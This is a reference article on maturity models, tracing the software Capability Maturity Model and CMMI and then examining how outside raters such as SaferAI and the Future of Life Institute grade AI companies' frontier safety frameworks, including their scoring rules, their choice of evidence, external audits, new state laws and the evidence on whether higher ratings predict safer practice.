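# Rating AI companies' risk management with maturity models

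## What a maturity model is and how a software organisation earned a level

A maturity model is a scale that ranks an organisation by how well established its working processes are, usually in about five steps called maturity levels. Since 2024, outside groups, above all the French nonprofit SaferAI, have rated the "risk management maturity" of companies that develop the most capable AI models. They mostly work from each company's frontier safety framework, a document in which the company says how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from those models. This kind of grading comes from software contracting in the 1980s, when a company had to open its internal records and let trained assessors question its programmers to earn a level.

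### The contractor problem

The US Department of Defense was buying more and more software and getting it late. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) cites an unpublished review of 17 large defence software contracts, which were scheduled to take 28 months on average. They overran by an average of 20 months, and none finished on time. The Software Engineering Institute opened at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1984 to work on such problems, and in 1986 the Air Force asked it for a consistent way to identify capable contractors.

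Watts Humphrey led the work and brought the levels to the institute from IBM. In his 1979 book *Quality Is Free*, Philip Crosby, a writer on manufacturing quality, had described five stages by which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Humphrey, adapted those stages to software.

The institute's first product was a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the organisation uses a formal procedure to estimate the size of its software. Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987) set the pass marks in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*. To reach level 2, a project needed "yes" on at least 80% of the level 2 questions and at least 90% of the most important ones, which were marked with an asterisk. Humphrey and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these percentages were arbitrary. For level 3, the assessors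 pooled the level 2 and level 3 questions and applied the same percentages, and they continued this way for the higher levels. Because the questions were pooled, a contractor with a perfect level 2 record could reach level 3 with well under 80% on the level 3 questions. The assessors then averaged the levels of the projects to get a level for the organisation.

Contractors and buyers soon mistook the questionnaire for the model itself. In 1991, after the questionnaire had been in use for four years, the institute published the Capability Maturity Model, a much fuller description of the levels. The standard version followed a workshop with about 200 software professionals. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) sets out what an organisation does at each level and why the levels come in that order.

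### What changes at each level

At level 1, *initial*, people improvise. A project may have a written procedure, but in a crisis the team drops it and goes back to coding and testing. Level 1 organisations often deliver working products, but late and over budget. Their results depend on an unusually good manager or team and don't last after those people leave. *The Capability Maturity Model for Software*, a shorter overview of the same model by Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, describes capability at this level as belonging to individuals rather than the organisation.

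Level 2, *repeatable*, is about project management. Managers base their promises on what earlier projects took, track cost and schedule, and control changes to the requirements. Projects in the same company may still work differently. Senior managers can see how a project stands at its milestones, but not much in between.

At level 3, *defined*, the company writes down one standard process covering both engineering and management, and each project tailors it to its own needs. A permanent group maintains the process, and the company runs a training programme to teach it. Programmers review one another's work for defects, even when the schedule slips.

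At level 4, *managed*, the organisation sets numerical quality goals, collects the same measurements from all its projects in one database, and learns the normal range of its results. Managers can then tell a real problem from ordinary variation. At level 5, *optimizing*, teams trace defects to their causes and change the process to prevent the same type of defect from recurring. They also pilot new tools and use the level 4 measurements to decide which ones to keep.

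The upper levels of the scale were partly conjecture. According to Humphrey, the institute and its licensees had collected assessments from 59 sites by January 1992 and found none at level 4 or 5, and most projects were at level 1. A year later, Paulk and colleagues knew of a few examples but admitted that they had defined the upper levels largely by analogy with other industries. They expected moving from level 1 to level 2 to take several years in some cases, and each later move to take about two years.

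### Key process areas and the staged rule

A description such as "managers track cost and schedule" is too vague to check, so the model divides levels 2 to 5 into 18 key process areas. Each area is a group of related practices with two to four goals. To reach a level, an organisation must satisfy all of that level's areas.

| Level | Key process areas | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Repeatable | Requirements management; software project planning; software project tracking and oversight; software subcontract management; software quality assurance; software configuration management | 20 |
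| 3 Defined | Organization process focus; organization process definition; training program; integrated software management; software product engineering; intergroup coordination; peer reviews | 17 |
| 4 Managed | Quantitative process management; software quality management | 6 |
| 5 Optimizing | Defect prevention; technology change management; process change management | 9 |

The goals of software project planning, for example, are that the project documents its estimates, plans and documents its activities and commitments, and gets everyone affected to agree to their part. More specific key practices support these goals. *Appendix C* of the institute's key-practices manual lists 15 activities for this area alone, including estimating the size of the software by a documented procedure. An assessor checking that activity would ask to see the procedure and the estimates, and to talk to whoever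 made them. According to Paulk and colleagues, a reasonable procedure contains size data from past projects, a written record of the assumptions, and a review of the estimates.

Another of the 15 activities is to identify, assess and document the project's cost, resource, schedule and technical risks. The 1993 model had no key process area for risk management, which appeared only as activities like this one within other areas.

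Doing the activity once is not enough, so the assessor also looks for signs that it will outlast the people who introduced it: a company policy behind it, money and training for the staff who do it, measurements of how well it is working, and audits of whether staff follow it. An organisation can satisfy a goal without using the model's practices if its alternative is adequate, but the assessors must record why they accepted it.

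The rule that turns goals into a level is strict. Masters and Bothwell (1995), in *CMM Appraisal Framework, Version 1.0*, give it in exact terms:

- An area is satisfied only if all of its goals are satisfied.
- A level is satisfied only if every area at that level and at each lower level is satisfied, or does not apply to the organisation's business.
- The organisation's rating is the highest level it satisfies.

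Under this staged rule, strength in one area could not offset weakness in another. A company that met 51 of the 52 goals and missed one in project planning would be rated level 1. Assessors could grade a goal "partially satisfied", but that counted as a miss. Nearly all the discretion in the system lay in judging whether each goal was met, which softened the rule. No organisation follows every practice on every project, so assessors could pass a goal despite weaknesses they considered insignificant.

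Paulk and colleagues justify this strictness by the order in which organisations learn. A company that writes an engineering process before it can plan its projects will abandon that process at the first serious deadline. If it starts measuring before its projects share a common process, nobody can compare the figures. If it changes the process before it knows its normal variation, it cannot tell whether the change helped. Paulk and colleagues also accept that organisations can benefit from higher-level practices early. Assessors often advised level 1 organisations to set up a process group, which belongs to level 3, though the group earned them no credit towards their level.

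This argument about sequence is reasonable, but whether organisations at higher levels built better software is an empirical question. Critics such as the software tester James Bach had doubts from early on.

### How an appraisal worked

In an appraisal, trained assessors examine an organisation's internal records and interview its staff. The sequence below comes mostly from the requirements that Masters and Bothwell wrote for all appraisal methods based on the model.

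The sponsor and the team leader decide which key process areas to examine and whether to cover the whole company, one site, a product line or a single project. The team must examine all the level 2 areas to conclude that the organisation has reached level 2, but examining only some of them may be enough to conclude that it has not. The team's members need at least 25 years of combined technical experience and ten of management, and the projects they sample should be typical of the company's work.

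People at the site fill in the maturity questionnaire, and the team tallies the answers. By 1993 the team used the tally to decide what to investigate further, and no longer to set the organisation's level.

Masters and Bothwell separate documents that direct the work, such as policies and plans, from documents the work produces, such as designs, status reports and minutes of meetings. The second kind is better evidence of what people do, because a policy may go unread. For every goal in scope, written evidence has to support at least part of what the team observes.

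According to Humphrey, the institute's own assessment teams spent five days on site and typically interviewed 50 or more people, most of them software professionals who were not managers. The teams met the project leaders on the first day and the practitioners on the second, and checked their preliminary findings with the project representatives on the third.

A remark in one interview becomes a finding only if several independent sources support it. These must include either the people who do the work or the documents the work produced. The whole team then agrees on a rating for each goal: satisfied, unsatisfied, not applicable or not rated. When evidence is limited, Masters and Bothwell prefer leaving a goal unrated to guessing.

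In the last step, the team works out the organisation's maturity level by applying the staged rule to the area ratings, which takes no further judgement. Masters and Bothwell required ratings of goals and areas but made the level optional, on the ground that a single number gives very little information about the state of an organisation's process.

### Helping a company and choosing a contractor

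The same model was used for two quite different kinds of appraisal. In a *software process assessment*, a company examined itself in order to improve. The team consisted of six to eight of the company's own senior professionals and one or two coaches trained in the institute's method. The results were confidential, and senior management agreed beforehand to act on the recommendations. Writing the action plan usually took three to nine months, and Humphrey advised a reassessment after about 18 months.

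A *software capability evaluation* was a buyer's audit. A team from the purchasing agency visited each bidder, chose several current projects from a list the bidder had submitted, and inspected how they ran, since the project up for contract did not exist yet. Preparing and carrying out each visit took the team at least two weeks. The buyer used the findings in analysing the risk of choosing that contractor. Staff had every reason to be candid in an assessment but careful in an evaluation, and Paulk and colleagues warn that training for one does not prepare a team for the other. They also warn that two appraisals of the same company can disagree just because one covered a whole division and the other a single product line.

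Humphrey thought it impractical for bidders to fake their results. He argued that a company that really controls changes to its software has review procedures, signed approvals and minutes of the board that decided on each change, and that a company that has never done the work cannot make up these records. In the few attempts he knew of, the evaluators noticed quickly and then doubted everything else they had heard. He was defending his own method, and he would not have known about successful fakes, but his argument explains why the method relied so heavily on internal records.

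### CMMI and its risk management area

The Software Engineering Institute's success with software led to more models, including ones for systems engineering and integrated product development, and a company that did several kinds of work had to use several models at once. In 2000 the institute merged three of them into Capability Maturity Model Integration, or CMMI. *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, released in November 2010, has 22 process areas and covers the development of products and services generally. As before, an organisation must meet the goals but may use acceptable alternatives to the practices. The name "managed" moved from level 4 to level 2, and level 4 became "quantitatively managed".

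The larger change was a second way of grading, introduced when the Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2002) came out in a "continuous" edition alongside the staged one. In the continuous edition, assessors give each process area its own capability level, originally from 0 to 5 and, since Version 1.3, from 0 to 3. The result is a profile, which might show a company at level 3 in risk management and level 1 in configuration management. Under the staged rule, the weak area would hold the whole company at level 1, and the overall rating would not show the strong one. Phillips (2010), in *CMMI V1.3 and Beyond*, counts 25 process areas in both editions, so companies faced largely the same content under either.

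Risk management now had its own process area. O'Reilly's *Risk Management*, an online extract from the published model, places it among the project management areas at maturity level 3. Its purpose is to identify potential problems before they occur, so that the organisation can plan how to handle them. wibas' *Risk Management (RSKM)*, a consultancy's copy of the model text, lists three goals: to prepare for risk management, to identify and analyse risks to determine their relative importance, and to mitigate them. In practice, an assessor expects a project to have decided in advance how it will rate likelihood and consequence and which thresholds require action, and then to have written and carried out plans for the most important risks.

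Because the staged scale places risk management at level 3, a company with excellent risk management but poor configuration control stays at level 1, and a buyer cannot infer from a level 2 rating whether a supplier satisfies the risk management area. The area covers risks to the project's own objectives, so harm to outsiders counts only if the company has made avoiding it one of those objectives.

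Carnegie Mellon no longer runs the model. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, acquired the CMMI Institute in 2016 and released version 3.0 of the model in 2023. The model's risk management area is now called Risk and Opportunity Management.

### Maturity scales for risk management itself

*Towards a Risk Maturity Model* (1997), by the British risk consultant David Hillson, applies a maturity scale to risk management alone. It has four levels, because Hillson thought that more would add ambiguity without making the model easier to use. A *naive* organisation does not see the need to manage risk and learns little from past projects. A *novice* organisation is experimenting with risk management, usually through a few interested individuals, but has no process that others could follow. A *normalised* organisation manages risk routinely on most or all projects,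 though it may not benefit every time. In a *natural* organisation, people at all levels think about risk habitually and use what they learn to pursue opportunities as well as to avoid losses.

Hillson placed an organisation on this scale by its culture, its process, the experience of its staff and how widely it applies risk management. These criteria are broader than the software model's. A company with a complete written procedure that its staff regard as paperwork would score well on process and badly on culture.

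The Risk and Insurance Management Society (RIMS), an American professional body, published its own model in 2006 for enterprise risk management, which covers the risks of a whole company rather than a single project. The model's five levels, from lowest to highest, are *ad hoc*, *initial*, *repeatable*, *managed* and *leadership*. Managers use an online questionnaire to score their own company on seven attributes, including how it handles its appetite for risk and whether it traces problems to their root causes.

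## Choosing the evidence and the rule that turns it into a grade

Anyone who grades AI companies from outside has to decide what evidence to read and how to turn it into one grade. Either decision can change which company comes first. SaferAI reads only the companies' frontier safety frameworks and takes a weighted average of its scores, so a company can make up for a weak area with a strong one, which the software model's staged rule did not allow.

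### Averaging, or judging by the weakest area

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies for SaferAI on 65 criteria, grouped into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards) and risk governance (who decides, and who checks them). Each dimension counts for a quarter of the grade. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent, in that order, for an average of 34 percent. OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35 percent, for an average of 33 percent.

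The averages in the table are SaferAI's. The ranking by weakest dimension and the reweighted results that follow it were recalculated for this reference from the same scores.

| Company | Average (%) | Rank | Weakest dimension (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 1 | Analysis, 21 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 2 | Analysis, 28 | 1 |
| G42 | 24 | 3 | Identification, 17 | 3 |
| Meta | 21 | 4 | Governance, 15 | 4 |
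| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5 | Governance, 11 | 5= |
| Microsoft | 18 | 6= | Identification, 7 | 9= |
| Amazon | 18 | 6= | Identification, 11 | 5= |
| xAI | 16 | 8= | Treatment, 5 | 11= |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 8= | Analysis, 11 | 5= |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | Treatment, 8 | 8 |
| Naver | 10 | 11 | Identification and analysis, 7 | 9= |
| Cohere | 8 | 12 | Analysis, 5 | 11= |

If a company's grade is its lowest dimension score, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 28% to 21%. Under a staged rule that required 25% in every dimension, only OpenAI would pass. Anthropic would also pass at 20%, and no company would pass at 30%. Even a company that matched the highest score among the twelve on every criterion would fail at 30%, because it would score only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation.

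Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the average score comes mostly from governance, where it is 14 points ahead. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the grade and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. OpenAI would rank above nine of the other eleven companies whatever the weights, because it scores higher than they do in every dimension.

One rule in between is to multiply the four scores and take the fourth root. A low score then pulls the grade down more than it would in an average, but doesn't determine the grade by itself. This rule gives OpenAI 33.0 and Anthropic 32.4.

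Offsetting is reasonable when one practice can substitute for another. SaferAI allows this within its criteria, so a company that lacks robust evaluations of its own can still get full marks by commissioning them from outsiders. An average also suits a reader who wants to know how much work a company has done overall, or whether it has done more since last year.

Averaging is harder to defend when the practices depend on one another. SaferAI asks companies to pair each key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how high a risk is, with a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. If a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous capability, for example, its safeguards must reach a stated strength. A threshold protects nobody without a safeguard, and a company is unlikely to build safeguards against a risk it never looked for. xAI's average of 16% ties with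 NVIDIA's because xAI scores 22% for identifying risks and 21% for analysing them, both above the median, but it scores only 5% for treating them. That 5% should matter more than the average to someone deciding whether to rely on xAI's framework.

A strict staged rule, however, can hide differences between companies. The software model applied the rule to individual goals, whereas a SaferAI dimension score is already an average over many criteria. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they say they will accept. If a rater required 25% there as well, every company would fail, including OpenAI, and the grade would no longer distinguish a company with a fairly detailed framework from one with almost nothing. A rater could reduce both problems by setting a minimum score for the dimensions that depend on one another and grading companies that meet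 it by their average, but would still have to justify the minimum.

### Adding up labels

SaferAI's researchers give most criteria one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Each score corresponds to a description, ranging from no mention of the matter in the framework to exemplary treatment of it. The descriptions have a clear order, but nobody has measured the distances between them, which an average depends on.

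The numbers assigned to a scale's labels can change which company ranks higher, even when the companies' frameworks stay the same. Suppose one company scores 10, 10 and 25 on three equally weighted criteria and another scores 0, 0 and 50. The second company is ahead, with an average of 16.7 to the first's 15. If the same seven labels are numbered from 0 to 6 instead, the first company scores 1, 1 and 2 and the second scores 0, 0 and 3, so the first is ahead with a total of 4 to 3.

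Stelling and colleagues space their scores more finely near the ends because, they argue, telling absence from minimal presence takes more precision than telling the middle grades apart. That is a reason to have a label between "not mentioned" and "partially addressed", but it doesn't settle how many points the label should be worth. Under their numbering, moving from "partially" to "moderately" addressed adds two and a half times as many points as moving from no mention to a bare mention. This may well be right, since a bare mention commits a company to very little, but it is a judgement about value, and a critic could make a different one.

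The spacing also magnifies disagreements between raters. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp, and choosing one instead of the other changes a criterion's score by 25 points. Several researchers reviewed the scores to limit such disagreements. SaferAI also published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so sceptics can assign different numbers to the labels and check which rankings change. If a company's label is at least as high as its rival's on every criterion, it cannot fall behind under any numbering that keeps the labels in order. One-point leads, like Anthropic's over OpenAI, are much less reliable.

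Letter grades have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from another nonprofit, converts its reviewers' letter grades to the numbers that American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. On that scale, moving from F to D- adds 0.7, about twice as much as any other step. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, so the index's table gives the company a C, but the text gives it a C+.

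A rater can avoid some of this by publishing a profile without a total, as the continuous edition of CMMI did, or by counting how many criteria reach a given label. But readers tend to want a single number. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a scorecard called AI Lab Watch, admitted when he launched a new version that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". In the comments on his *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), one reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many of them, and another asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. He replied to the first that the numbers were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better substitute.

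### What the rater reads

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything the companies had published. Stelling and colleagues later narrowed SaferAI's evidence to the companies' frameworks, for three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in 2022, but if its current framework omits this, an outsider cannot tell whether the practice continues. Second, large companies publish more, so counting everything could favour them. Third, model cards, the documents that accompany a new model, vary in depth even within one company.

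Because SaferAI grades promises, it will underrate a company with careful staff and a thin document and overrate one that writes well but ignores its own text. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The criteria also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything. A drafter who knows the criteria can also write a framework to satisfy them. SaferAI itself helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

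The ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind depends heavily on which evidence is graded. SaferAI scores Meta slightly higher, at 21% to DeepMind's 20%. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 21% in July 2025, and Stelling and colleagues quote a later figure of 20% for DeepMind. Stein-Perlman used public information to grade what companies do to avert extreme risks, and the written framework was not one of his seven categories.

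His weights make it possible to trace where the gap of about 16 points came from. Risk assessment, mainly whether a company tests its models properly for dangerous capabilities, counted for 27% of the grade. DeepMind scored 29% on it and Meta 1%, which accounts for 7.6 points. Another 3.9 points came from publishing safety research and helping outside researchers, on which DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%. SaferAI gives no credit for past research or for tests that appear only in a model card. It rewards Meta for setting out concrete threat scenarios and for more detailed promises to monitor models after release, and it marks DeepMind down for discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

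Even between these two companies, the ranking depends on the weights as well as the choice of evidence. If risk treatment, where DeepMind is 7 points ahead, counted for a little over a third of SaferAI's grade, with the rest shared equally, DeepMind would overtake Meta on the same evidence. Such a small adjustment can't explain the 16-point gap on AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman called his weights and scores "largely judgment calls", and he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its figures show how things looked then.

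The Future of Life Institute draws on the widest range of evidence. Its Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected company documents, benchmark results and press investigations up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators in each domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+.

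The rule also affects how these companies compare. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie if each company were graded by its weakest domain, because both got their lowest grade, a D+, in existential safety. Six of the nine companies, including Meta, got an F in that domain.

For its safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and the evidence SaferAI had gathered, but left the grading to its own experts. They put DeepMind ahead of Meta, with a C to Meta's C-. Comparing these grades with SaferAI's is an imperfect test of whether different graders reach different results from the same material, because both companies had revised their frameworks since SaferAI graded them. For Anthropic, SaferAI used the May 2025 version, while the institute's experts saw the February 2026 revision and criticised it for retreating from a promise to pause development unilaterally.

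The institute also sends the companies a 35-question survey covering matters they rarely publish, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties with the outsiders who test their models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A survey can reveal good practice that a rating based only on frameworks would miss, but the companies are reporting on themselves. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their answers and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Answering the survey is also one of its 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can lose marks for that as well as for whatever it left unexplained.

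In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria. The same year, Dotan and colleagues built a maturity model on the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a voluntary guide for organisations of all kinds that build or use AI. Their model could apply to a bank or a hospital, whereas the rubric was meant for the safety frameworks of a handful of developers. Stelling and colleagues note that Alaga and colleagues proposed the rubric without grading anyone, and object that a company can't tell from a broad criterion such as "robustness" which practices would satisfy it. They still expect frameworks that do well on their own 65 criteria to do well on the rubric too.

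### Getting inside the company

None of these raters can compare a policy with records of the work and then question the people who did the work, as a software appraisal team did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar process for AI companies. Auditors would see governance records, training processes and the inside of the models, and would interview staff. They would examine the whole company, because harm can come from a model used only internally or from a stolen one.

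Brundage and colleagues also define four "AI Assurance Levels". Unlike maturity levels, these grade the audit rather than the company. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take the company's word for. Level 1 is the best of current practice. They recommend level 2, with more confidential access and a broader look at the organisation, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so a visit every year or two would not be enough. They want auditors to inspect governance and other slow-changing things periodically, do a new review after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring in between.

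The law is moving slowly in this direction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. For a rater, this means more documents and some legal pressure on companies to do what the documents promise, but no outside audit.

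Unlike the laws in California and New York, Illinois's AI safety law requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

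Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

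This is much of what an appraisal supplied, and no current rater can produce the assessment of internal controls. But the audit provision mentions materials and not interviews, which appraisal teams relied on to find out whether anyone followed the written policy. More importantly, the software assessors held every company to the same goals, whereas the Illinois law lists ten topics that a framework must cover and lets each company decide how demanding to be on each. A company that faithfully follows a lax framework could therefore get a clean report. A rater would still need criteria like SaferAI's to judge the framework itself, and could use the audit to find out whether the company follows it.

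The newest commitment has the nearest deadline but is the least binding. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon, both of which SaferAI rates, did not sign. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which calls the accord nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors before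 agreeing on standards for the controls those auditors would check.

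## Testing whether a higher rating means safer practice

Anyone who relies on a rating assumes that it has predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts the outcome it stands for. Software researchers could test this for maturity ratings because projects record defects, costs and delays. Most of their studies found better results at higher maturity levels, but the evidence comes from few companies and concerns ordinary faults. People who rate AI companies have far fewer outcomes to test their ratings against.

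### Fewer defects at higher levels

*How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared about 34 projects in Motorola's Government Electronics Division and reported fewer defects at higher maturity levels. Projects at level 2 averaged 890 defects per million lines of code, against 411 at level 3, 205 at level 4 and 126 at level 5. These rates are based on each program's equivalent length in assembly language. A problem counted as a defect only if the team failed to catch it in the phase of work where it arose.

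The maturity levels probably explain only part of the improvement. Motorola was also running its Six Sigma quality programme and a campaign to cut development time tenfold, and Diaz and Sligo acknowledge that these contributed. Each project rated its own level, and there were only five to nine projects at each level from 2 to 5. Many projects were unfinished. The division was by then trying to start all new projects at level 5, so the level 5 projects may have been younger, with less time for defects to surface. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for how much work each project had completed, but that doesn't fully correct for defects that only late testing finds. Some results also got worse from one level to the next, with level 3 projects about a fifth less productive than level 2 projects.

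A collection of such reports would look favourable even if the model often failed. El Emam and Birk (1999) point out in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* that companies rarely publicise a failed programme. Companies that made little progress usually have no figures to publish, because keeping good measurements is part of being mature.

Statistical comparisons of many projects suffer less from this problem. El Emam and Birk list several in which higher maturity was associated with fewer defects or with costs closer to plan. They also list a study of 15 projects in one organisation that found no strong evidence of such a link, although every relationship was in the expected direction. Their own study used a different process standard and found that higher ratings for software design were associated with better project performance in organisations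 with more than 50 IT staff, but the evidence was weak in smaller ones.

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from one large IT firm. Products made with more mature processes tended to have higher quality. The extra process took effort, but the firm saved more effort by having fewer defects to fix.

*Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, by Agrawal and Chari, examined 37 projects from four firms, all at level 5. Only the size of the software predicted how many defects reached the customer. Staff skill and the quality of the requirements made no detectable difference, and Agrawal and Chari conclude that mature processes even out such factors. But they had no projects from lower levels for comparison, and defect counts for only 31 projects, too few to rule out moderate effects. The firms also chose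 which projects to report.

### Severe defects

Counting all defects equally can hide the ones that matter most. Hewlett-Packard aimed to cut both total defects and serious defects tenfold. After nine years, it had cut total defects by a factor of six but critical and serious ones by only 2.5, so the serious ones made up a larger share than before. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter cite this case in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* and test whether the same thing happens as a company climbs the maturity levels. Their question is the closest to what AI raters want to know.

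The study used twenty years of data from one company that was building a single inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code. The company rose from level 1 to level 5, with a brief drop from level 3 to level 2. Appraisal teams from outside the site set the levels. The developer and the customer recorded 7,545 defects, 6,190 before the customer accepted the software and 1,355 in use afterwards, and checked each other's severity ratings. About 60% of the defects were severe, meaning that they crashed the system or caused a functional failure that the business could not work around.

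Harter and colleagues then estimated the probability that any given defect was severe, using a method called probit regression. The inputs were the maturity level at which the team built the software and the project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements. For defects found in use, in a project that is average in all other respects, the equation comes to:

probability of severe = Φ(0.348 − 0.370 × (level − average level))

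Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The average level is about 2.3, so the probability is 80% at level 1 and 26% at level 5. The table gives the estimates for each level. "Simple" and "complex" mean half a standard deviation below and above average complexity.

| Maturity level | Severe share of defects found in development, average project (%) | Severe share of defects found in use, average project (%) | Found in use, simple project (%) | Found in use, complex project (%) |
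|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| 3 | 58.3 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 55.6 | 39.5 | 47.2 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 17.4 |

The evidence is much stronger for defects found in use than for defects found in development. For development defects, the simple correlation between maturity and severity was almost zero (−0.009). The effect became statistically significant only when Harter and colleagues let it vary with the project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements. When requirements were ambiguous, maturity made little difference to the severity of development defects, presumably because a disciplined process doesn't help much if nobody knows what the software should do. This is discouraging for AI companies, which often can't specify in advance what a safe model would do.

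The percentages also show only the share of defects that were severe. The number of severe defects could have risen even as their share fell from 80% to 26%, if the total number of defects had more than tripled, though earlier studies found that totals fall as maturity rises.

The study is weaker than its large number of defects suggests, because the maturity level applied to the whole company and changed only a few times in twenty years. Anything else that improved steadily over the period, such as testing tools or the developer's knowledge of its customer, could look like an effect of maturity. Harter and colleagues checked team experience, staff turnover and team size and found no significant effect, but they couldn't check every possible factor. The company had also chosen to pursue higher levels and succeeded, so its results may not apply to a company that adopts the same practices reluctantly.

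A larger problem with applying this to AI is that AI companies' frameworks are mainly about disasters that should not happen even once. Severe defects turned up in the inventory system hundreds of times, so the company could learn from them and the researchers could count them. Practices that catch frequent faults may also help to prevent rare disasters, but these studies provide no direct evidence that they do.

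### Bach's objections and Curtis's reply

In *The Immaturity of CMM*, James Bach (1994), who had worked on software processes at Borland, argued that the evidence proved very little. The success stories could equally be evidence that people do well when they work together on anything. Nobody had run a controlled comparison of the model with other ways of improving. Borland and Microsoft were successful and innovative but would probably rate at level 1, while IBM rated highly and had mishandled a large air traffic control project. Bach also thought that companies would pursue the rating for its own sake, which he called "level envy".

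Bill Curtis, who helped write the model, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that a controlled experiment was impractical because few companies would volunteer for the control group and few shareholders would accept "placebo improvements". He answered Bach's point about Borland and Microsoft by noting that most of the personal computer software companies advertising in 1983 and 1984 had since disappeared, so Bach was looking only at the survivors. This is a good answer, but the model's published success stories have the same bias.

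Curtis said that IBM officials blamed the failure on skipping many of their standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. If so, the process may have been sound, but the high rating still misled anyone who took it as a forecast. The model describes dropping procedures under pressure as level 1 behaviour.

Curtis conceded more on level envy. He had heard executives say "Level 5 by 1995!" and later lower the target to level 2 or 3. When everyone in the company wants the next level, he wrote, the follow-up assessment becomes an audit with canned answers. He also said the model was not designed for advanced research laboratories. Today's AI companies are partly such laboratories, so the favourable software studies are weaker evidence for them than for an established contractor.

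Bach wrote in a 1999 postscript that he had come to see the model as a useful list of issues, but still a bad philosophy of software engineering. His demand for a comparison with alternatives is still reasonable. Harter and colleagues compared one company with its own past, so their studies can't show whether another improvement programme would have done as well.

### What happens after an AI company gets its grade

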